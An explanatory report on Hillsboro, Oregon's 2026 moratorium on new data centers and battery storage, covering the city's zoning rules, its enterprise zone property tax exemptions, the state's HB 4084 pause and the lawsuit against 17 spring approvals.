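# Hillsboro, Oregon's 2026 Moratorium on New Data Centers and Battery Storage

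## Why does Hillsboro have so many data centers, and how were they approved?

On July 27, 2026, the City Council of Hillsboro, Oregon, voted to stop accepting land use applications for new or expanded data centers and battery storage facilities for 120 days. A land use application is a developer's request for the city's permission to put a given use on a given site, made before any building permit is issued. Bartholomew (2026) reported in *Hillsboro approves data center moratorium*, for Oregon Public Broadcasting, that the vote was unanimous. No other Oregon city had adopted such a halt. According to the City of Hillsboro's notice, *Land Use Moratorium Enacted on Data Centers & BESS Facilities* (2026), the council wanted time to decide how these facilities fit its long-term plans and whether to change the Community Development Code, the city's zoning and development rules.

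### From farm town to data center hub

Hillsboro is a suburb west of Portland, in the fertile Willamette Valley. It began as a farming town and is now the center of the "Silicon Forest", the area's cluster of technology companies. The chip maker Intel is there, and Courthouse News' *Paradise paved* lists Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and Oracle among the other companies with operations there. Fiber-optic cables between the West Coast and Asia also converge under the city. Companies that move a lot of data across the Pacific can shorten delays by locating close to those cables.

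In April 2026 Dan Dias, the city's economic development director, told a state advisory committee that companies choosing a site consider speed to market, operating costs, fiber, clean and reliable power, land, taxes and incentives, and a workforce able to build and run the facilities (Dias, 2026, *Data Centers and Hillsboro*). Hillsboro could offer something in nearly every category. Besides its cables and technology workers, it has a large industrial district on its north side and a state incentive program that exempts new investment from property tax for three to five years.

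It is hard to tell how much each of these factors mattered. The Columbian's *Another huge Hillsboro data center will start construction this summer* credits property tax breaks with making the city a hub over a decade. But the newspaper also reported that Hillsboro began limiting the tax savings in 2016 and that construction continued anyway. This is only weak evidence that other factors mattered too, because the city reduced the tax breaks but did not end them.

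Hillsboro's data center capacity has grown quickly since 2020. The industry measures this capacity in megawatts of available electric power. CBRE's *Hillsboro's Data Center Inventory Grows 334% Since 2020* (2024) reports that another 280.8 megawatts were under construction at the end of 2023, enough to more than double existing capacity. Data Center Frontier's *Hillsboro Data Center Market Boosted by Significant Pre-Leasing* reports that tenants had leased 199 megawatts in advance as 2022 began. Most of the construction then under way was a single facility leased entirely to one social media company, which the trade publication took to be Meta.

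### What the buildings are for

A data center is a building or campus that houses computer servers, with the power and cooling equipment they need. The City of Hillsboro distinguishes three common kinds on its public information page:

- **Enterprise:** usually a small, private facility that one company runs for its own use.
- **Colocation:** a facility whose owner provides space, power, cooling and security, while one or more tenants bring their own equipment. This is the most common kind in Hillsboro, and the city describes such facilities as usually small to medium in size.
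- **Hyperscale:** a very large facility, designed to expand rapidly as demand for computing grows.

These kinds of data center overlap in practice. QTS's *Hillsboro 1 Data Center Campus* advertises an 88-acre property on Huffman Street with more than 200 megawatts of power. QTS is a landlord, so the campus is colocation by business model, but it is larger than medium-sized.

The city's figures do not show how much of this computing serves artificial intelligence. The city cites a 2025 study by the property firm Jones Lang LaSalle, which found that 80% of Hillsboro's data centers support technology industries and development, 15% support cloud computing and 5% support telecommunications. This breakdown has no separate category for AI, and an AI company's servers could plausibly fall into either of the first two. It is also unclear whether the percentages refer to the number of data centers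 or to their capacity. The city's page refers to data centers, while Right Now Oregon's *Hillsboro expands data center discussion as new projects push total* (2026) gives the 80% as a share of capacity. The two measures could differ a good deal because one large AI campus can use as much power as many small buildings.

AI companies are present in Hillsboro. Courthouse News names CoreWeave and Nvidia among the defendants in a June 2026 lawsuit over Hillsboro tax breaks. CoreWeave rents out computing power, mainly for AI, and Nvidia designs the chips that most large AI models run on. Adobe and Dropbox, which sell more ordinary software and file storage, are also defendants. "AI data centers" is therefore a fair description of some of what companies are building in Hillsboro, but it doesn't fit the city's data centers as a whole.

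The moratorium also covers battery energy storage systems (BESS), which are sets of large batteries that store electricity from the grid or a site and return it later. A utility might charge them when demand is low and draw on them in the early evening, when people come home and use more electricity. The City of Hillsboro's August 2026 survey, *Data & Energy Storage in Hillsboro*, defines these systems to include the battery cells, their enclosures, and the cooling and control equipment around them. Hillsboro already has a lithium-ion facility on Huffman Street, in the city's densest cluster of data centers. It can deliver up to 75 megawatts of power, and how long it can do so depends on how much energy its batteries hold.

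### How many data centers there are

Published counts of Hillsboro's data centers in 2026 range from 18 to 35. The lower counts come from the city, some of them through Right Now Oregon and Daily Tidings' *Washington County Will Not Pause New Data Center Projects for Now*. The higher counts come from the website Data Center Maps, which Bartholomew (2026) cited in *Hillsboro residents push back on 'data center explosion'* in June and again in July.

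| Date (2026) | Total | Acres | What it covers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 18 sites | about 429 | Built or under construction | City of Hillsboro |
| June | 21 sites | about 470 | 16 built, 5 under construction or seeking permits | Right Now Oregon |
| July | 23 sites | 570 | 16 built, 7 under construction or seeking permits | Daily Tidings |
| June | 34 data centers | not given | Data Center Maps listings | Bartholomew |
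| July | 35 data centers | not given | Data Center Maps listings | Bartholomew |

Most of the gap arises because the city counts sites, while industry directories tend to list each facility separately. A site can hold one building or several, so the whole QTS campus can be a single entry in the city's count. Baxtel, by contrast, lists Flexential Hillsboro 1 and Flexential Hillsboro 6 separately, though they have the same operator. If Data Center Maps does the same, 34 or 35 listings for roughly 20 sites is about what one would expect.

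The city's own total rose because new projects entered the pipeline. Three applied between March and June, while the number of finished sites was 16 in both June and July. In June, the finished sites covered about 346 acres and the five unfinished sites covered another 124. The city's total of 21 excluded five potential sites it knew of, covering about 177 acres, that had not yet entered the permitting process.

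Acreage is a better measure of scale than the number of sites, because Hillsboro's sites range from 3.5 to 95 acres. The city described both 429 and 470 acres as about 8% of the North Hillsboro Industrial Area, and both can be correct only because of rounding. 570 acres would be about 10% of the same area.

Press reports often mix up these units. Axios' *Oregon backlash to data centers grows* reports 21 data centers "completed or under construction", which leaves out those still seeking permits. Bartholomew's July article cites the 35 listings and, from the city, "at least seven additional" sites. Adding them to get 42 would mix buildings with sites and might count some projects twice, because Baxtel's entry for Flexential Hillsboro 6 describes land the company had acquired for a future building. In the spring, officials approved 17 applications for tax breaks, seven of them for data centers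 already in operation, but Courthouse News reported these as "17 new data centers".

### How a project won approval

Hillsboro's code sorts land uses into categories, and each zone allows, limits or bars each category. Data centers had no category of their own. The code, as published on eCode360, an online library of local laws, lists "data storage, processing and information technology centers" as an example of "Industrial Services", along with exterminators, truck stops, tire retreaders and welding shops. Data centers don't fit the category's general description well, since it concerns the repair and servicing of machinery, but the classification meant they could be built almost anywhere a welding shop could.

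Hillsboro allowed data centers in all industrial zones, one commercial zone and three mixed-use zones, according to the city's August survey. Dias was more cautious in April, saying that most industrial zones allowed them, but some capped their share of the area or accepted them only as an accessory to another use. The tighter rules applied in the most recently designated industrial areas, Jackson East and Meek. Elsewhere, two zones had nearly 500 acres of built or approved data centers by August, with about 293 in the Industrial Sanctuary zone and 203 in Industrial Park.

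The Industrial Sanctuary zone is for land that was brought inside the regional urban growth boundary for industrial use. The boundary limits how far the Portland area may spread. Parts of the industrial district are still outside the city limits, and the city applies this zone when it annexes them, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Planning, Zoning & Permitting*. Under the old rules, a data center was therefore an allowed use on that land as soon as the city annexed it.

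The rules for battery storage were even less clear, since the code did not specifically address it. When a use is unlisted, the Planning Director, a city official, can issue a "Director's Interpretation" that decides which existing category it belongs to.

Where zoning allowed a data center, the developer usually needed only a Type II review. Under the City of Hillsboro's *Type II Application Procedures*, the developer files an application and pays a fee, and the city checks that the file is complete. The city then mails a notice to owners of property within 200 feet and allows at least 14 days for written comments. There is no public hearing, and the developer doesn't have to hold a neighborhood meeting. The Planning Director approves the project, approves it with conditions or denies it, using "reasonably objective" criteria that leave only limited discretion. The process takes about four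 to six weeks once the application is complete.

The applicant, or anyone who commented in time, has 15 days to appeal. Appeals go first to the city's Planning Commission, then to the state's Land Use Board of Appeals. A resident who missed the comment period cannot appeal, and 200 feet is not far in a district of very large industrial lots. A developer with land use approval still needed building and utility permits, and had to apply separately to the city's economic development staff for any tax break.

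A Type III review is slower and more public. The City of Hillsboro's *Type III Application Procedures* require notice to property owners within 500 feet at least 20 days before a mandatory public hearing, where people can comment in person or in writing. Most applicants must also hold a neighborhood meeting. An elected or appointed body decides the application and has much more discretion in applying the criteria. The process usually takes three to four months.

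Kipperlyn Sinclair, a council member and a plaintiff in the tax-break lawsuit, wanted data centers to go through the Type III process, which Courthouse News described as a public hearing followed by a recorded council vote. Sinclair told Courthouse News that council members were "giving away our governing authority". Type III does guarantee a hearing, but according to the code's table of procedures on eCode360, the Planning Commission decides a Type III development review, and the council takes it up only on appeal. Courthouse News also reported that in July the council required a full hearing for new projects, but the city's notice of the July 27 vote mentions only the halt on applications.

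A hearing would have let residents speak before a public body that would make the decision. That body still could not have rejected a data center simply because people disliked it, since a Type III decision must rest on the code's criteria and the facts in the record. To keep data centers out of a zone that allowed them, the council had to change the code, which takes a Planning Commission recommendation and then a council decision. The council took a first step toward such a change on June 9, when members asked staff to look into creating a separate use category for data centers and allowing them in fewer places, according to the City of Hillsboro's *June 9 Special Work Session on Data Centers* (2026).

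## How do the tax breaks work, and why did 17 applications arrive in one spring?

Hillsboro's three-to-five-year property tax exemption comes from Oregon's enterprise zone program. New business investment inside an enterprise zone can qualify for the exemption. A city, county, port or tribal government sponsors each zone, and Hillsboro has sponsored its own since 2006. According to the City of Hillsboro, the current zone expires on June 30, 2028, and the statewide program on June 30, 2032.

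### How a company gets the exemption

The Oregon Legislature's *Chapter 285C* (2023) sets out the basic rules as they stood before lawmakers changed the statute in 2026. To qualify, a company must provide goods or services to other organizations, through activities such as manufacturing, processing or shipping. The statute excludes most retailers, restaurants and housing businesses. It also excludes companies significantly engaged in leasing space to others, which could seem to rule out colocation data centers because they rent space to other companies, but the city treats data centers as eligible.

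The process runs in this order:

1. The company applies before it starts construction or installs equipment. It describes the planned investment and estimates how many people it will hire.
2. City staff hold a conference with the company about the requirements. The county assessor may take part.
3. A company that wants five years instead of three signs a written agreement with the city. The city must post the terms on its website for 21 days before an agreement takes effect, with the company's name removed.
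4. The city and the county assessor authorize the company.
5. The company builds. Unfinished property can be exempt for up to two tax years.
6. Once the property is in use, the company files a claim each year, and the assessor exempts 100% of the property's assessed value.

The exemption covers new buildings, additions and newly installed equipment, but not land. It applies to property a company leases or owns. A landlord can therefore hold an exemption for a building while a tenant holds another for the servers inside, which helps explain why software companies apply alongside data center developers.

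In return, the company must normally raise its employment in the zone by 10% or by one job, whichever is greater. If it invests $25 million or more, the city can set a different minimum. A company that breaks the conditions can lose the exemption and owe the taxes it avoided.

Hillsboro adds its own conditions, listed in the city's *Hillsboro Enterprise Zone Program* (2025). The company's average hourly wage must be at least 102% of Oregon's minimum wage ($16.63 in 2025), rising to 125% ($20.38) in years four and five. Tualatin Riverkeepers, an environmental group, argues in *Data Centers* that these minimums do little to guarantee good jobs. They don't show what data centers actually pay, but they are low compared with the same program's requirements elsewhere. In rural zones and smaller metropolitan areas, a company generally has to pay new employees an average of at least 150% of the county's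 average wage to get a fourth and fifth year. In large metropolitan areas like Portland's, the statute lets the zone's sponsor set the conditions.

### New equipment can earn a new exemption

When an exemption ends, the building goes onto the tax roll permanently. Equipment must spend at least one year on the roll before the company replaces, disposes of or moves it, according to the City of Hillsboro's *Q&A* (2026). The same asset can't be exempt twice, but the company can apply for a new exemption on new equipment it buys for the same site.

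This matters more for data centers than for most businesses because servers age quickly. A company could install servers, pay no tax on them for five years, pay for one year and then replace them with a new exempt set. In that extreme case, the servers would be taxable for one year in six, after losing much of their value. In estimating the effects of the 2026 law, state economist Olen (2026) calculated in *Revenue Impact of Proposed Legislation* that replacing some equipment every five years would make the fourth and fifth exempt years 5% to 15% more costly to local governments.

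Exemptions can follow one another on a single property, as the Japanese company NTT's plans show. According to 1000 Friends of Oregon's *Petition for Writ of Review and Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the legal challenge to the spring approvals, NTT signed six contracts for a site on Jackson School Road. The first covers 2036 to 2041, the second 2038 to 2043, and so on until the last ends in 2051.

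The contracts listed in the petition span 15 years, and each covers a separate investment. Property exempt under the first contract would become taxable in the early 2040s, while newer property beside it stayed exempt. The land would be taxable throughout. Press accounts have made these contracts sound like one very long exemption. An Oregon Capital Chronicle article in Philomath News described "25 years of back-to-back waivers" in some cases, and reported that NTT would owe no property tax on parts of its expansion until 2051.

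### What companies pay in return

A company pays a one-time application fee of 0.1% of its planned investment, up to $50,000. The larger charges are percentages of the abated tax, which is the property tax the company would have owed without an exemption.

The main fee is the community service fee, which depends on how much tax the city and other local bodies give up for each job the company creates. If they give up $20,000 or more per job, the company pays 33% of the abated tax in years one to three and 50% in years four and five. Below that threshold, it pays nothing for the first three years and 25% in years four and five. The company also pays a school support fee in years four and five, regardless of how many jobs it creates. Hillsboro charges 15% of the abated tax for this fee, the minimum under state law, which allows up to 30%.

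As an illustration, take a company with $10 million of abated tax each year for five years, paying the maximum community service fee. (In reality the amount would change from year to year as equipment lost value and the company added more.)

| Years | Abated tax | Community service fee | School support fee | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | $30.0 million | $9.9 million | none | $20.1 million |
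| 4–5 | $20.0 million | $10.0 million | $3.0 million | $7.0 million |
| All five | $50.0 million | $19.9 million | $3.0 million | $27.1 million |

The company pays $22.9 million of the $50 million back in fees and keeps $27.1 million, or about 54%. Most of its gain comes in the first three years. To qualify for the lower community service fee, it would need to create more than 500 jobs. It would then pay $8 million in fees over five years and keep $42 million.

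The fees also fund different things than the taxes would have. Community service fees pay for job training, small business support and scholarships for first-generation college students. The city's *Q&A* states that they do not fund general services, so they don't replace the tax revenue that would have gone to the fire service or the parks.

### How much tax is involved

In 2025, 12 data center companies and tenants held exemptions on property with a market value of about $7.2 billion, according to the City of Hillsboro. All data centers and their tenants, including those without exemptions, had property worth about $11 billion in total and still owed about $61.1 million in property tax that year.

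The usual figure for the tax breaks is $84 million in 2026, from reporting by The Oregonian that the 1000 Friends of Oregon petition cites. The petition also cites an estimate of nearly $300,000 in tax breaks per job. Dividing the first figure by the second gives somewhat more than 280 jobs at the data centers. The average tax break per job was far above the $20,000 threshold for the lower fee, and most of the data centers probably pay the maximum.

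The abated tax can't be calculated by multiplying $7.2 billion by a tax rate, because Oregon taxes assessed value, which is often well below market value. The $84 million is an annual figure, although Courthouse News reported that the law "has saved data developers here around $84 million in taxes", which could easily be read as a total for all years.

Figures from different sources are hard to line up:

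- An OPB story reposted by CommunityPlus cites The Oregonian for statewide savings of more than $45 million for data centers in standard enterprise zones in 2025, rising to $85 million in 2026.
- The article in Philomath News, also citing The Oregonian, puts tech companies' savings in Washington County alone at nearly $90 million in 2025.
- State officials Albertine and Held (2026), in *State and Local Incentives*, give $39.1 million for data centers statewide, out of $68.3 million for all businesses in standard zones.

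Different tax years probably explain much of the difference between the totals. Oregon's tax year starts in July, so the same tax year can be labeled 2025 or 2026, and the officials' figure looks closest to the one for the earlier year. Whichever total is right, data centers receive a large share of the tax breaks. In the officials' table, they held 20 of the 156 exemptions but accounted for 57% of the abated tax.

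In 2019, Hillsboro's data centers employed 86 people and received $3.1 million in tax breaks, or about $36,000 per job, according to Oregon Business' *Data Fields*. By 2026, the tax breaks were about 27 times as large, while the implied number of jobs had little more than tripled.

### Why the loss to schools reaches the whole state

Property tax supports schools, cities, counties, fire districts and parks. For schools, Oregon's funding formula spreads a local loss across the state.

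The formula sets a total for each school district, based mainly on its number of students, with extra weight for students who cost more to teach. Local property tax counts toward that total, and the State School Fund supplies the rest. When an exemption reduces the property tax that goes to Hillsboro's schools, their state grant rises to cover most of the difference. Unless lawmakers add money to the fund, all districts then end up with slightly less per student.

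If local school revenue fell by $1 million and lawmakers replaced none of it, a district with 3% of the state's weighted students would lose about $30,000. The loss would be the same whether the exempt data center was in the district or 200 miles away.

The company pays the school support fee to the district where the property stands, but the district can't keep the whole benefit. Public.Law's *ORS 285C.162* shows that the same formula counts the fee as local revenue when the state divides up the State School Fund, so the district's state grant falls accordingly.

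Districts far from Hillsboro therefore have a stake in its tax policy, and the statewide teachers' union is among those challenging the spring approvals. The nonprofit Good Jobs First estimated that tax abatements of all kinds cost 191 Oregon school and education service districts $275 million in 2024, according to Philomath News. City and county services have no comparable formula for sharing their losses. All such figures are calculated as if the companies would have made the same investments without the tax breaks, so they overstate the loss where a tax break actually brought a data center to Hillsboro.

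### What HB 4084 paused

House Bill 4084 began as Governor Tina Kotek's plan to expand the enterprise zone program. It allowed local sponsors to extend an exemption by up to ten years after the third year, instead of up to two. The Portland Tribune's *Oregon would temporarily bar expanded tax benefits for data centers* (2026) reported that critics called the bill a boon for data centers. In early March, Representative Nancy Nathanson, a Democrat from Eugene, proposed excluding new data centers, and Kotek's office supported the change.

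The final wording, in the Oregon Legislature's *House Amendments to B-Engrossed House Bill 4084* (2026), bars officials from authorizing a company's exemption for a data center project until 90 days after the 2027 legislative session adjourns. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *New Oregon Law Impacts Data Center Development Statewide* (2026), expects that to mean fall 2027 or later. Supporters wanted to give the governor's Data Center Advisory Committee time to study the industry before lawmakers decided what to do next.

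A second provision, which has no end date, bars data centers from getting the fourth and fifth exempt years. In the illustration above, the company would pay $20 million in tax for those two years instead of $13 million in fees, and the tax would go to schools and general services as usual. Olen estimated that this change would bring local governments across Oregon about $27 million a year starting in 2030–31.

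The law left other tax breaks available. Davis Wright Tremaine calls the paused program Oregon's largest property tax incentive, but it abates much less tax for data centers than the rural program does. Albertine and Held list $233.6 million in abated tax for data centers in long-term rural enterprise zones, about six times their figure for standard zones. Hillsboro can't use the rural program, so the pause removed the main tax break it could offer data centers. They could still seek a partial exemption there through the state's Strategic Investment Program.

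### Three months to apply

The House passed the bill on March 4, 2026, and the Senate followed on March 6. It became law on March 31 and took effect on June 5, according to the legislation tracker FastDemocracy (2026), though the city gives the effective date as June 6. Companies had about three months' notice that the exemption would close, and they could still apply during that time.

Seventeen applications arrived from eight companies. The 1000 Friends of Oregon petition gives these dates and exemption periods:

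| Applicant | Applications | Signed in 2026 | Exemption periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| SI POR03 (two affiliates) | 2 | March 27 | 2030–2035 and 2031–2036 |
| Flexential | 1 | April 8 | 2033–2037 |
| Nvidia | 1 | April 21 | 2027–2031 |
| Adobe | 1 | April 22 | 2026–2032 |
| NTT | 6 | April 24 | Six periods between 2036 and 2051 |
| QTS | 2 | April 28 | 2031–2036, perhaps others |
| Dropbox | 1 | April 28 | 2029–2033 |
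| CoreWeave | 3 | May 1 | 2030–2036 (two) and 2031–2037 |

Fifteen of the 17 applications came in April or on May 1. The city calculated that an application filed after May 7 could not get through the approval process in time. The petitioners believe the city approved the whole group around May 27 and the county did so around June 4, the day before the law took effect. Approved projects keep their tax breaks, but a company gets nothing if it never builds. Several of the exemptions would not begin until the 2030s, so the rush may have secured tax relief for investments the companies were years from making.

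The 17 applications covered 11 sites, according to the City of Hillsboro. Seven applications were for planned reinvestment in existing data centers, one at each site. The other ten were for four vacant sites that companies had already bought for data centers. NTT filed six of those ten applications, for successive stages at one address. The applications therefore pointed to new construction on four sites, though a site may eventually hold several buildings.

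Bartholomew described the 17 as applications for "new data center developments", which leaves out existing facilities. Two weeks later, OPB's *Hillsboro mayor's absence looms large in heated data center discussions* (2026) mentioned them but gave the total as 15 developments, which matches neither the city's count of applications nor its count of sites.

### Could the city have refused?

The city says its staff had no choice. In 2017, the council appointed the city manager to run the zone, and the economic development director handled applications on the manager's behalf. The council did not vote on individual applications. Patrick Preston, a city spokesperson, told the Oregon Capital Chronicle that "it would not have been legal" for staff to reject applications that met state requirements. Preston added that lawmakers could have let local governments refuse applications before the pause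 began, but did not.

The statute supports the city on the basic three-year exemption. The sponsor and the assessor "shall authorize" a company that is eligible and has made the required commitments. They could not refuse because they knew the program was about to close or thought the tax break was a bad deal.

State law did not, however, require Hillsboro to offer the fourth and fifth years. It provides that a company and a sponsor "may enter into" an agreement for the extra time. The city chose to offer those years in its local policy, and the periods in the petition suggest that the spring applicants generally received them. Staff may well have been bound to follow that policy, but the council could change it for future applicants.

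The council also had some control over the first three years. It could set job-related conditions for new applicants or ask the state to end the zone. Ending it early could have stopped Hillsboro from creating another for up to ten years, and companies already in the program would have kept substantial rights. The city says staff must use the rules in force when a company applies, so the council would have had to act before the spring applications arrived to affect them.

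## What does the tax-break lawsuit claim, and where does it stand?

On June 22, 2026, opponents asked the Washington County Circuit Court to cancel the 17 approvals from that spring. The state's pause on new data center exemptions had begun less than three weeks earlier. The case, number 26CV30954, concerns only tax exemptions, and the opponents did not ask the court to stop any construction.

### Who is suing whom

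1000 Friends of Oregon, which campaigns to protect the state's land use system, filed the petition with 11 others. The other organizations are Tualatin Riverkeepers, the volunteer network Tax Fairness Oregon, and the Oregon Education Association, a union of about 41,000 educators. The remaining eight petitioners are farmers and residents of Hillsboro and the surrounding county. They include two elected officials suing in a personal capacity, council member Kipperlyn Sinclair and Tammy Carpenter, who is on the school board in neighboring Beaverton.

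The petitioners are suing the city, the county and three officials: Dan Dias, who ran the enterprise zone and signed many of the decisions; Robby Hammond, the city manager; and Eric Olson, the county's director of assessment and taxation. The eight companies behind the applications are "opposite parties", Oregon's term for private parties in this kind of case. The petitioners don't accuse the companies of breaking the law, but the companies could lose their exemptions. Some early reports got these details wrong, including one in Philomath News that counted seven companies and dated the filing to Tuesday, June 23. The court's stamp is dated Monday, June 22.

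The petitioners say the exemptions harm them by taking money from schools and local services. Carpenter's district, for example, cut 88.5 licensed staff, closed an elementary school, and still faced a $16.6 million shortfall for 2026–27. The exemptions can explain only part of these problems, and the petitioners also blame decades of low state spending on schools.

### Four claims, repeated for each applicant

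The petitioners rely mainly on a writ of review, an Oregon court procedure for testing whether a local body acted within its powers, followed procedure and had evidence for its decision. For each applicant, they claim that officials exceeded their powers, skipped required steps, lacked evidence and misread the law. The last claim adds little because it depends on the other three.

The plaintiffs give their full reasoning only for NTT and apply it to everyone else by reference. They state some allegations as fact and others only as things their lawyers reasonably believe the evidence will confirm.

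| Allegation | Section of Oregon law | How the petitioners state it |
|---|---|---|
| The contracts run past the end of the zone and the state program | 285C.245, 285C.255 | As fact |
| The city did not post the complete contract terms for 21 days | 285C.163 | As fact |
| The city did not attach summaries of its conferences with applicants | 285C.140(5) | As fact |
| The applications lacked required information | 285C.140(2) | As fact |
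| The city and county did not make all the required findings | 285C.140(6)–(7) | As fact |
| The city did not notify the county in time about the conferences | 285C.140(4) | On belief |
| Any findings on eligibility lacked evidence | 285C.140(6) | On belief |
| The city approved the applications around May 27, and the county around June 4 | None | On belief |

### Can a tax break outlast the zone?

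The petitioners argue that the zone manager had no power to commit the city to tax breaks long after the zone and the statewide program expire. Hillsboro's zone is due to expire in mid-2028 and the statewide program in mid-2032. The petitioners' best example is NTT's six contracts, under which the first exemption would not begin until 2036 and the last would run from 2046 to 2051.

The general rule in the Oregon Legislature's Chapter 285C supports the petitioners, because it bars officials from granting an exemption for property that a company builds or installs after a zone has ended. But the chapter also has exceptions, which the petitioners do not discuss. A company that applied before the zone ended can still claim an exemption afterward if it remains authorized and finishes the work "within a reasonable time and without interruption". This seems to cover the 2032 end date too, because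 the same section lists the end of the state program as one way a zone can terminate.

An exemption is therefore not unlawful just because it runs past 2028 or 2032. The harder question is what counts as a reasonable time, since the section gives no number of years. For its exemption to start in 2046, the property in NTT's last stage would have to be in use by about the start of that year, more than 17 years after the zone's current end date. NTT could describe the campus as one continuous project built in stages. But it signed a separate contract for each stage, and a judge might doubt that work finished in the 2040s was completed within a reasonable time after a 2026 application.

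The city could also argue that the question is premature, because approval does not guarantee an exemption and a company must still qualify when it claims one. A judge could uphold the contracts and leave the county assessor to decide, years from now, whether NTT had built quickly enough. But the statute does give approval some legal force, making it "prima facie evidence" that the property will be exempt, which means it is sufficient proof unless someone proves otherwise.

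Another exception allows a company that is still in the program when a zone ends to apply for further exemptions there for ten more years, provided it starts building before its existing exemptions run out. Lawmakers evidently expected some tax breaks to begin long after a zone had closed. But this exception doesn't clearly help NTT, because it covers applications made after the zone ends, and NTT signed its contracts in advance.

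The argument is much weaker against some of the other companies:

- Adobe's and Nvidia's exemptions begin before the zone expires, and the law expressly lets exemptions that have already begun run their course.
- Eight applications, from SI POR03, QTS, Dropbox and CoreWeave, have exemptions that appear to begin between the zone's expiry and the end of the state program. Dropbox's would begin in 2029, so it might need to finish its work only months after the zone expired.
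- Seven applications, NTT's six and Flexential's one, have exemptions that begin after the state program ends.

The petitioners claim their reasoning applies "with equal force" to every company, but a judge could accept it for NTT and reject it for Nvidia. Hillsboro could also renew its zone in 2028, which would narrow the gap for all the companies.

### Did the city publish the contract terms?

A contract takes effect only after it has been posted on the city's website for 21 days, and the petitioners allege that Hillsboro never posted the complete terms of the 17 contracts.

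The city has some legal grounds for withholding information. On its data center page, it says the law bars it from publishing company names and confidential or proprietary information. Another section of the statute exempts company records from public disclosure if they identify a particular property or reveal investment plans before approval.

The result will probably depend on what the city put online. The city has a good defense if it posted the contracts with only protected details blacked out, but if it posted just a short summary, the petitioners have the better argument, because the statute requires the city to publish "the terms of the agreement". Showing that the notices were hard to find would do little to help the petitioners, because a state rule reproduced in Justia's *Oregon Administrative Rules* lets the city decide where on its website to post a contract and whether to draw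 attention to it.

The city had enough time to comply. The city and Dropbox signed the last of the contracts around May 8. If the city had posted that contract the same day, it could have taken effect on May 29, a week before HB 4084 did.

The petitioners also argue that the city should have posted the authorizations, its formal approvals of the companies' applications. This argument looks weaker, because the posting requirement covers agreements between the city and a company. The first three exempt years depend on the authorization, and the contract adds only the fourth and fifth. If the petitioners won on posting alone, a company might therefore lose the last two years but keep the first three, which account for most of its savings.

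### Could the city fix a mistake now?

A city that forgot to post a contract could normally post it late and wait 21 days, but the petitioners claim that HB 4084 prevents this. They give no detailed reasoning, but the bill's wording helps them. Under the Oregon Legislature's final amendments, the exemption period "may not be extended" for property used in operating a data center. Putting a contract into effect after the law changed therefore looks like a forbidden extension.

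The city could answer that the deals were already done. The statute requires the city and each company to sign a contract by the date of authorization, and they had signed all 17 contracts before the law changed. Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, also reads HB 4084 as preserving tax breaks for data centers that already had approval, but the firm does not discuss what happens if that approval was defective, which is the point in dispute.

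If the court also canceled the authorizations, the companies would have to reapply. They could not get new ones until the state's pause ends, and then for three years at most. The wait would probably hurt Adobe and Nvidia more than NTT, because their exemptions start sooner. NTT would have years to reapply for its first stage, if Hillsboro still had a zone.

### Did officials make the required findings?

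The petitioners allege that officials did not make all the findings the statute requires before approval, and that the evidence would not have supported those findings. These claims are hard to judge without the officials' files, which the petitioners want the court to obtain.

Part of the claim concerns the exception that lets data centers qualify. The statute excludes companies that lease out space, unless a company's facility serves its own statewide, regional, national or global operations. The petitioners say this exception covers NTT. If they are right, NTT is eligible, but the city had to formally find that the project would "significantly enhance the local economy", promote the zone's purposes and increase employment. The petitioners allege that the city made no such finding and lacked adequate evidence for one.

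A data center creates few jobs for its cost, but even a few could count as an increase. Whether it significantly enhances the local economy is more open to dispute.

The city could reply that NTT qualifies under the ordinary rule, as a provider of services to other businesses, and that no formal finding was necessary. That reply is risky because it would raise the question of whether NTT mainly leases space. The answer could also vary by company, since QTS is a landlord, while Adobe and Dropbox use servers to run their own products.

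Some of the petitioners' public complaints are broader than their legal claims. In a press release from 1000 Friends of Oregon (2026), Sinclair objects that the zone links wealthy industrial areas with lower-income neighborhoods to justify the tax breaks. None of the four claims challenges the zone's boundaries.

The petitioners also complain that staff acted without oversight from elected officials, but the council delegated that work to the city manager in 2017. They might have a better argument under a section they don't cite. Under that section, when a large investor uses a special hiring minimum instead of the standard one, the council must set that minimum by resolution at the time of approval. It is unclear whether any of the spring applicants used one. The petitioners have reserved the right to amend their case once they see the records.

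### How the city and county have responded

Neither government has said much publicly about the lawsuit. County spokeswoman Sarah Cagann said the county "reviewed the applications we received, consistent with the law", according to Willamette Week's *Opponents Sue to Block 17 Proposed Data Centers in Hillsboro* (2026). City officials did not respond to questions for Bartholomew's *Hillsboro data center fight heads to court* (2026).

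The city said earlier that staff had to approve any qualifying application. That doesn't answer the claim about posting, because the city must publish the contract even when it has to approve the application.

That position could still help the city in another way, because a writ of review is available only for "judicial or quasi-judicial" decisions, in which officials apply legal standards to particular facts, much as a judge would. If staff had no discretion, the city might argue that they were only processing paperwork. The petitioners have prepared for this argument by adding eight backup claims that ask for a declaratory judgment, in which a court states the parties' legal rights.

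The city and the companies could also object to the timing. A petitioner has 60 days from a decision to seek a writ, and the petitioners state that they met this deadline for every final decision. But the city signed four of the contracts, two with SI POR03 and one each with Flexential and Adobe, between 61 and 77 days before the petitioners filed. The challenge to those four is on time only if the later approvals count as the final decisions. The petitioners state the dates of those approvals only as their belief.

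### Where the case stands

On June 23, Willamette Week reported that the city and county had not yet responded in court. In July, Courthouse News reported that a judge had the case, but it did not mention a ruling. As of early December 2026, the press does not appear to have reported a stay, a hearing, a ruling or an amended petition, or any answer, motion or brief from the governments or the companies. The court's docket may contain filings that the press did not cover.

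The petitioners had asked for an immediate stay of the local proceedings, but by their own account the city and county had finished approving the applications by June 4, so a stay might have had little effect. The approvals remain in force unless a court cancels them.

The petitioners want the court to cancel the contracts and authorizations and to award them legal fees. They are not asking for back taxes. The page title of TechRadar's October article *Oregon residents organize against data center tax breaks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the suit as an attempt to "claw back $85M". That is close to the petitioners' figure of $84 million for data center tax breaks in 2026, most of which must come from earlier approvals that they are not challenging.

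In a separate case, Beaver Ventures, a unit of the data center company Digital Realty, lost a Hillsboro tax break over its paperwork. The company sought exemptions for two data centers for the 2024–25 tax year and put claims under two authorizations, from 2017 and 2023, on the same form. The Oregon Tax Court ruled that the company had not filed correctly and must pay a $3.42 million tax bill, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Center's Property Tax Break Denial Affirmed by Oregon Judge* (2026).

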